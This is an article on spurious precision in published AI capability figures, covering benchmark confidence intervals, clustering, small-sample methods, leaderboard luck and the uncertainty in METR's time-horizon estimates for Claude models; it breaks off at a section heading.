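# Spurious precision in published estimates of AI capability and risk

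## What it means for a number to be too precise

Spurious precision, or false precision, is the fault of stating a number more finely than the evidence behind it can distinguish. Statisticians complain of it in medical journals, and it turns up often in published figures about artificial intelligence: test scores to a tenth of a point, arrival dates for advanced AI to the month, probabilities of extinction to two decimals. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes. Beside that figure METR gave a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw, of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, here half the time.)

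The interval around the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes spans more than eighteen hours. A main author on METR's original time-horizon paper has written that the measure "is not precise" and said they had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On that view, even the 4 is in doubt, and the measurement is far too coarse to resolve the 49 minutes.

### Precision and accuracy

The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement among repeated measurements of the same thing, and *measurement accuracy* as closeness to the true value. A bathroom scale that reads 72.4 kg every time a 70 kg person steps on it is precise but inaccurate. Its decimal is not spurious, because the scale shows the 4 at every weighing. METR's figure of 4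 hours 49 minutes might be exactly right by luck, but the minutes would still be spurious, because nobody could expect a second measurement to reproduce them.

People also use "precision" for the number of digits in a written figure. A figure is spuriously precise when its digits imply closer agreement among repeated measurements than anyone would find. That agreement is precision in the metrologists' sense, and it is usually expressed as a number, such as a standard deviation. Accuracy is not, and JCGM notes that no established method exists for expressing it as one. So an interval printed beside a result normally describes scatter, which can be very small even when the results center on the wrong value.

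### Significant figures

Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, imagines a doctor who sees 1 patient in 7 recover on a new treatment and reports the proportion as 14.285% (correctly rounded, 14.286%). That figure has five significant figures, the digits that remain when one ignores the decimal point, any leading zeros and some trailing ones. A sample of seven patients is too small to justify that precision. One recovery more or fewer would have changed the result to 29% or 0%, so even the first digit is uncertain. "1 in 7" is the better report because it shows the sample size.

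*Too many digits* (Cole, 2015) collects overly precise numbers that Cole came across as a statistical reviewer for medical journals. One article gave an odds ratio, which compares how likely a side effect is with and without a drug, as 22.68, with an interval of 7.51 to 73.67. Cole would print 23 (7.5 to 74), or even 23 (8 to 70). The number of decimal places doesn't show whether a number is too precise, because precision also depends on the unit. Two articles on birth weight both used two decimal places, but one reported 3.05 kilograms and the other 3465.31 grams, which gives a baby's weight to a hundredth of a gram.

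How many digits to keep depends on the uncertainty, so somebody has to estimate the uncertainty first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instructs calibration laboratories to round the uncertainty to two significant figures and then round the result to the same decimal place (*Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values*, 2019).

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

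A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess for an unknown quantity. METR's 4 hours 49 minutes is one, and so is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The benchmark's questions are only some of those that its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to fall from the score on the whole population. The typical distance, due to the luck of the sample, is the standard error. Where each answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

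standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p for the proportion correct and n for the number of questions.

If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, p is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on each side of the 80% score, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. If many testers each drew 100 fresh questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that any one interval, once computed, has a 95% chance of containing it.

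The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so each extra digit of precision requires many more questions. Halving the standard error to 2 points takes 400 questions, and getting it to 1 point takes 1,600. A 95% interval a tenth of a point wide would take about 2.5 million. Lewis's seven patients give a standard error of 13 points and an interval whose lower end falls below zero, a sign that the sample is too small for the formula.

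### Four layers of uncertainty

The square root accounts for sampling uncertainty, which comes from testing only some of the possible questions, runs or people. METR's interval accounts for the same uncertainty. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws tasks at random from its own set (170 tasks when it measured Opus 4.5) and recomputes the horizon each time to see how much it varies. Neither method accounts for grading errors, a badly chosen formula, or a test that measures something other than what it is named for.

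Measurement also introduces error. METR needs to know how long each task takes a human, which varies from person to person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes an analyst's study of this noise, which suggests that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The published interval leaves that noise out. Grading adds error too, since many benchmarks now use a language model to judge other models' answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much results depend on which judge the tester picks. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, with a panel of three judge models, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%.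 Across a safety and a political-ideology application, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been roughly two to three times as wide.

More questions do not cure this. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

A/N + B/M

where A is the spread between questions, N the number of questions, B the spread between judges and M the number of judges. Ten thousand questions make A/N tiny and leave B/M where it was. The usual interval tracks only A/N, so it closes in on whatever value the chosen judge happens to favour. Messing found this in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers: as the number of comparisons grew, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value less often.

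Model uncertainty is doubt about the statistical model, meaning the formula or assumptions that turn the data into a number. METR assumes that success falls with task length along a particular S-shaped curve, and reasonable alternative curves lower its recent estimates by up to 35%. The problem is older than AI evaluation. For *Nonstandard Errors*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*, 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. Sampling could not explain the sizable differences in their answers, and the participants underestimated how large those differences would be. Rounds of peer review narrowed the spread.

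A number can also be too precise because the quantity it measures is poorly defined. This is partly a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name says it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about 78% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested; "harmlessness" is a typical case. Metrologists call the resulting limit on precision definitional uncertainty, and JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity. A room has no single temperature to a thousandth of a degree, however good the thermometer, and it is hard to see how harmlessness could have a value to a tenth of a point.

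Testers can remove some of this vagueness by stating what a score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The same score can estimate either, but the uncertainty interval for the wider universe has to be larger because it accounts for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one.

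A standard interval usually covers little besides sampling error, and many benchmark results come without even that. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Election polls give some idea of how much error a sampling-only interval leaves out, because they can be checked against the vote. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results, using a margin of error based on the same square root. About 23% of the polls missed by more than the margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. Morris estimates that the real uncertainty is roughly double the stated figure, and attributes the gap to factors such as who declines to answer and how pollsters guess who will vote.

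The sources of uncertainty that an interval omits do not always matter so much. METR's analyst found that most reasonable changes of method kept the estimate inside the published interval, which was already very wide, but still thought the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. When a sample is small, sampling error can far outweigh the other sources. A benchmark with thousands of questions has a narrow sampling interval, so the omitted sources are more likely to account for most of the uncertainty.

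### A test for a spurious digit

A digit is spurious if a reasonable repetition of the study, or an equally defensible method, would change it. METR has in effect run this test on its own estimate for Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised and larger set of tasks, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes originally and 4 hours 30 minutes when METR ran the old tasks on new software. The minutes are therefore spurious, and "about 5 hours" is barely defensible. In Messing's paper, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. The tenths in any one of those scores depend on which wording the tester picked.

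The test takes judgement, since people disagree about which methods are equally defensible, and nearly everyone's figures fail it if it is applied strictly. One of NIST's worked examples gives a correction of 1.36 mg with an uncertainty of 0.58 mg, so a repeat could easily change both the 3 and the 6. This does little harm because the uncertainty is printed beside the figure. METR also printed an interval with its estimate of "around" 4 hours 49 minutes. The estimate becomes misleading when someone quotes it without the interval.

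The extra digits come from the calculation and are not a sign of bad faith. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits its curve and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That task length has as many decimals as the computer stores, and nobody chose the 49. The decimals are useful during a calculation, and NIST and Cole both advise keeping full precision through every intermediate step and rounding once, at the end. Cole gives the example of a hazard ratio, a comparison of the rates at which something happens in two groups, that had been rounded to 0.03. Reversing the comparison means dividing 1 by that ratio, and the answer could be anywhere from 29 to 40. Lewis makes the same point about guesses. Rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10% before multiplying it by anything carries an error of one sixth into every later step. Lewis would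 keep the 12% even in the final report, with a note of how much it might change, though others think a guess should look like a guess.

A spurious digit is a fault in how someone reports an estimate, and the estimate may still be very useful. The METR author who could not choose between 3.5 and 6.5 hours still stands by the paper's main result, the growth rate of time horizons. The horizons range over several orders of magnitude, from seconds for early models to hours for recent ones, so the slope of the trend hardly depends on whether the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, is half a second or three seconds.

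## Benchmark scores reported to a decimal place

Most benchmark scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, so readers can estimate from the number of questions how many digits are meaningful. Developers report these scores to a tenth of a point when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. On many well-known benchmarks the tenths are spurious, and the gap between first and fifth place is often too small for the test to measure reliably.

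### From answers to a score

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times, which gives 3,264 answers per model. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it yes or no, and the score is the percentage of yeses.

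That percentage depends partly on the tester's choices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, scored 97.8% at a very high reasoning setting and 94.9% at a low one. The grader also matters, though apparently not much here, because a second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct or defensible.

The number of questions limits a score's precision, whatever settings are used. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software skill, has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 points. By the standard error formula in the previous section, a score of 80% on 500 questions has a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.5 points, so a model could solve 17 more or 17 fewer tasks and still score within that interval.

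For 97.8% on 544 questions the same formula gives plus or minus 1.2 points. Kelly and colleagues print 1.5, having allowed for the resemblance between questions in a family. They publish an interval beside every score. These are their five top-ranked models:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
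| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (±1.6) | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |

In the middle column all five intervals overlap. The top one reaches down to 96.3% and the bottom one up to 97.3%.

The right-hand column gives a stricter score, which credits a model for a family only if it answers all four of the family's questions correctly four times each. The average for the five models falls from about 97% to 85.8%. The intervals are three to four times as wide, partly because there are only 136 families, but the range of scores grows even more, from 2 points to 12. The stricter score separates first place from fifth, because the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval (88.1%) is above the top of Gemini 4 Carbon's (86.9%).

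A single-try score of 96% fits two very different models. One always fails the same 4% of questions. The other fails any question one time in 25. The first would pass between 84% and 96% of the families, depending on how its bad questions were distributed among them, and the second would pass only 52%, which is 0.96 multiplied by itself 16 times. Real models fall in between. Averaged over the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score. (Part of that is refusals, which count as failures. Counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.)

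The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the test is deliberately harder for models than ordinary use. Neither column therefore estimates how often these models fail on everyday questions.

### Clusters, pairs and sample size

In a 2024 paper, Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended several corrections, including one for groups of related questions. All of them follow from treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population. Much of the current debate about error bars on AI tests starts from this paper.

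The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. Many are not. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong together. Miller's remedy, which comes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs. If the questions in a cluster have nothing in common, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary variance remains. If a model always gets all the questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong, each cluster counts as a single question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction about tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model,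 from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew small tests from larger pools of real results and found that how much clustering matters depends on the benchmark. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

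SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from just 12 software projects, but projects explain only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. On GSM-Symbolic, templates explain about three quarters. Under a textbook formula, a share ρ widens the confidence interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source. For GSM-Symbolic, with ten variants per template, the factor is 2.8. Forty SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave an estimate about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random would.

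Asking each question several times also makes a score more precise, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Repeated runs reduce only the variance between runs. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, six runs per question cut the total variance by five ninths compared with a single run, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

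The most useful recommendation concerns comparisons. A test can separate two models even when their intervals overlap, because both models answered the same questions, but people often take the overlap to mean that it cannot. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 380, so they score 80% and 76%. Their intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% and 72.3% to 79.7%, overlap considerably. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has an interval from −1.1 to +9.1, which includes zero.

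Comparing the answers question by question does separate the models. Suppose both were right on 350 questions, both were wrong on 70, A alone was right on 50, and B alone was right on 30. Only the last 80 questions help show which model is better. The variance of the per-question difference is 80/500 − 0.04² = 0.158, its standard error is √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points, and the interval for the difference runs from +0.5 to +7.5. Hard questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's removes that shared variation.

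The two published percentages are not enough for this calculation. If the models had disagreed on 120 questions, split 70 to 50, the scores would still be 80% and 76%, but the interval would run from −0.3 to +8.3 points. The calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' results, which Miller asks developers to report.

The same reasoning shows in advance how large a test has to be. To detect a true gap δ with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time, a tester needs about

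n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the per-question difference. With V at 1/9, a value Miller regards as reasonable, a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, 500 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 4.2 points.

### Small benchmarks

All the intervals so far assume that an average of many answers follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many tests of advanced models are too small for that assumption. Tests are often small because expert questions are expensive to write. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning contests, and LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task when they wrote.

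A score of 90% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, so the 95% normal interval is 90% plus or minus 11 points, and its upper end passes 100%. The formula works even less well for a perfect score. For 20 right answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model never fails.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both faults. The normal method estimates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true accuracy p, calculates the standard error for a model of that accuracy, and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For 27 right out of 30, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. It extends further below 90% than above because a model with a true accuracy of 75% could fairly easily score 90% by luck, while there is little room above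 90%. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Kelly and colleagues use it for their most lenient score, which credits a family if any one of 16 answers is right. Most of their models score 100% on that measure, and the paper gives their interval as 97.3% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method. It starts by assuming that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the answers. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + w, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 27 right answers out of 30, the interval is 74% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this one has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, given the starting assumption.

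To compare the methods, the three researchers simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 sets of answers for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Normal intervals contained it too rarely at every size, though at 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated rates. When the questions came in clusters, even intervals based on the clustered standard error were unreliable on small tests, and of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters was reliable.

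The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. The researchers checked this by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than normal ones. They agree that the normal formula works well enough once its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody knows beforehand how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take one line of code. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the choice hardly matters. Wilson's interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, and the normal one is 76.5% to 83.5%. On 30 questions it matters a lot. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a 2026 software package that goes further and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

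Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, tend to be small and clustered. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built a statistical tool for such data, which it describes in *HiBayES*. The tool fits one hierarchical statistical model to all the results, with levels for repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a subject area, and the areas themselves. Each area's estimate therefore depends partly on results from the other areas. An area with four tasks and a perfect score gets a wide interval and an estimate below 100%, pulled toward the overall average, while the estimate for an area with 400 tasks stays close to its own result.

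UK AISI tried the tool on three kinds of problem. In the first, it tested one model on several benchmarks of different sizes and did not have to pad or discard data to make the sizes match, which an ordinary t-test often requires. In the second, it compared two models across subject areas, and the tool gave much the same differences as t-tests but a fuller account of the uncertainty. The third was GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, many of which an AI model solves either every time or never. A simple statistical model in which every attempt has the same chance of success fits such results badly, and the institute got a better fit by letting the chance vary from task to task. The tool adds model uncertainty, however, because the analyst has to decide what the levels are and how results vary within them.

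### From scores to ranks

Many of the best-known agent benchmarks report point estimates with no formal intervals or significance tests. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists five influential examples: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It attributes the omission to cost, and notes that the papers behind these benchmarks mostly emphasise large gaps between systems, for which an interval matters less. Two exceptions are τ-bench, which repeats each task to see whether an agent succeeds consistently, and BrowserGym, which reports uncertainty on its success rates. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review, concludes that methods for reporting uncertainty already exist but are adopted unevenly.

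A leaderboard makes the omission worse, because sorting turns any gap into a difference in rank. The top scores also tend to be too high, because among many models of similar ability, the one in first place probably had good luck with the questions. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries were tied for the lead at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 500, ranked all the entries on that draw, and noted how far the winner's score exceeded the same entry's score on the full set. Over 5,000 draws, the excess averaged 0.9 points after a correction for the smaller size of each draw, so their adjusted score for the leaders is 78.3%.

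The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks. Seven of those rises were smaller than the part of the leading score estimated to be due to luck. Under Miller's assumptions, a benchmark would need about 13,600 tasks to reliably detect a true gap of 0.8 points.

The order of the entries is also unstable across the same draws. The top two entries had probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0% of coming first, and the third had a probability of 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval of plausible ranks and group entries whose intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, thirteen entries are in the top group. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated luck at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of them several models shared the top group. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, from the same year,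 also argues for intervals on ranks over intervals on scores.

The mathematical guarantee behind the correction assumes that models within a group are exactly equal in ability. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization, so they tested the correction by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

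A German benchmark gives an idea of how far down a table the problem goes. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models for use in public administration, at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company. They then counted how many of the 38 pairs of neighbours in each ranking had intervals that did not overlap:

| Task | Separable neighbours, of 38 | Models that cannot be told apart from the top one, including itself |
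|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 7 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 2 | 16 |
| Extracting topics | 1 | 7 |

One model is clearly best at summarizing, but for answering questions, the researchers advise users to treat the top 16 models as equal and choose among them on other grounds, such as energy use.

These counts probably overstate the problem, since checking whether intervals overlap is too strict a test. Comparing models question by question would separate more neighbours. The counts also depend on how the benchmark combines its datasets. Dalerci and colleagues weight every dataset equally, so that their own small German ones count as much as the large public ones. Weighting by size instead would shrink the top group for question answering from 16 models to 4, but the scores would be less specific to German administration, which would probably reduce their construct validity. The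 intervals also leave out the choice of grader, which mattered here. On faithfulness to the source text, a judge model from Mistral gave an average of 0.898, while one from OpenAI gave 0.823.

### When every model answers the same questions

Some people argue that sampling error doesn't apply to leaderboard scores, because every model took the same test. On this view, if a model solved 396 of the 500 tasks, its score is exactly 79.2%.

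This has a sound statistical basis. When a tester draws n questions from a finite pool of N, the variance due to the choice of questions is multiplied by 1 − n/N, so it is zero when the tester uses the whole pool. A claim about only those 500 tasks therefore has no uncertainty from choosing questions. When Qiu left out corrections of this kind, predictions of how much more scores would vary with fewer sources were off by 13% to 35%.

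When the questions are fixed, only the variation between runs remains. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, this makes up two thirds of the variance of a single run, so fixing the 500 questions would narrow the interval only from plus or minus 4.4 points to 3.6. With six runs it would be 1.5. Results from Kelly and colleagues show that real models differ widely in how much they vary between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.9% of their questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so a repeat on the same questions would hardly change its score. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the two figures are 85.4% and 60.9%. The tenths in a fixed-test score may therefore be real for Astra, but they depend much more on the run for Luna.

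The larger problem is that most people consult a leaderboard to learn which model is better at programming, which is a question about NIST's wider universe of similar tasks, not just those 500. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applied a stated target and a rule for handling uncertainty to SWE-bench and two other agent benchmarks, and found that differences between closely ranked models were often unresolved.

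Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons more precise, and paired analysis already uses this. But for a company whose code is not in any of the 12 SWE-bench projects, even the usual interval is too narrow. If each project had about 42 tasks, the clustering formula would widen the interval around a score of 80% from ±3.5 points to more than ±5.

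## METR's time horizon, reported to the minute

A benchmark score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. METR's time horizon addresses this problem by converting success rates into hours and minutes of human work, and METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The conversion takes several steps, each of which introduces its own errors.

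### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's task set from early 2026 contains 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR times skilled professionals attempting it, discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

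Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to the results is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a human time t, the formula comes to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a lone task, and not 16 times.

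The same two numbers give the task length for any other success rate p:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon at an 80% success rate is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR also publishes this figure, but it is not an independent measurement. If a model improves on long tasks, its 80% horizon can fall, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately.

METR computes its confidence interval by bootstrapping. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve to each resulting sample. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The original paper needed roughly 300,000 curve fits, mostly for this purpose.

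Drawing families and tasks matters more than drawing attempts, because a model's repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all fails. The actual share is 83%.

### Two estimates for Claude Opus

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. The upper end is therefore about 11 times the lower end, or about three and a half doublings. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every seven months, so the interval spans about two years of progress. METR nonetheless reports the estimate to the minute, which is about a third of one percent of its value. "About 5 hours, probably between 2 and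 20" would have been as informative.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the specific number literally. The task set included only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve well past the data.

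The curve's shallow slope adds to the uncertainty. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, and putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the model succeeds on 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, so an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate near the 50% crossing would double or halve the horizon. With 19 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 11 points.

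Moving Opus 4.6's time horizon by one minute changes its predicted success on a 12-hour task by about 0.02 percentage points. Estimating the horizon to the minute would require a standard error that small, which would take nearly six million tasks.

As with benchmark scores, a comparison between two models that attempted the same tasks is somewhat more reliable than the estimate for either model alone. A METR note from January 2026 says this too, but adds that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

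### How much the method matters

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would be 58 minutes for an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

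METR then published a set of tests showing how far other defensible choices would move the results. The effects were largest for Opus 4.6, which was then closest to the edge of the task set:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
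| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because a better record on short tasks produces a shorter horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If it predicts 99.9% and the model succeeds on only 90%, those few failures count heavily against the fit, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Occasional failures on tasks of a few minutes thus added about three hours to the estimate for Opus 4.6.

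METR's analyst tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve, including some that allow for careless failures and some that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. Several other methods, including the standard one, did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

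About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's analyst thinks the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems. So a handful of tasks accounts for 4 hours 48 minutes of the estimate, almost exactly the horizon METR first gave Opus 4.5.

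The human times are uncertain as well. Where METR had both an expert's estimate and successful human attempts, the analysis suggested that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely than not to be too long. To correct for this, the analyst added extra noise to the human times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. But adding the same amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, and the analyst could not rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

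METR found that reasonable choices mostly keep the estimate inside the published interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval's upper end is 12 times its lower end. The estimate in the table's last row is almost exactly at the lower end, and every row after the first lowers the estimate. When the errors are mostly in one direction, the middle of the interval is no longer the best guess.

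Some other choices would raise the estimates, however. METR discards failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after six hours still provides evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Using ordinary averages of human times instead of geometric means would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. Faster engineers would have lowered them, though, and METR says that staff at leading AI laboratories would probably have been faster than the people it hired.

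### Running out of long tasks

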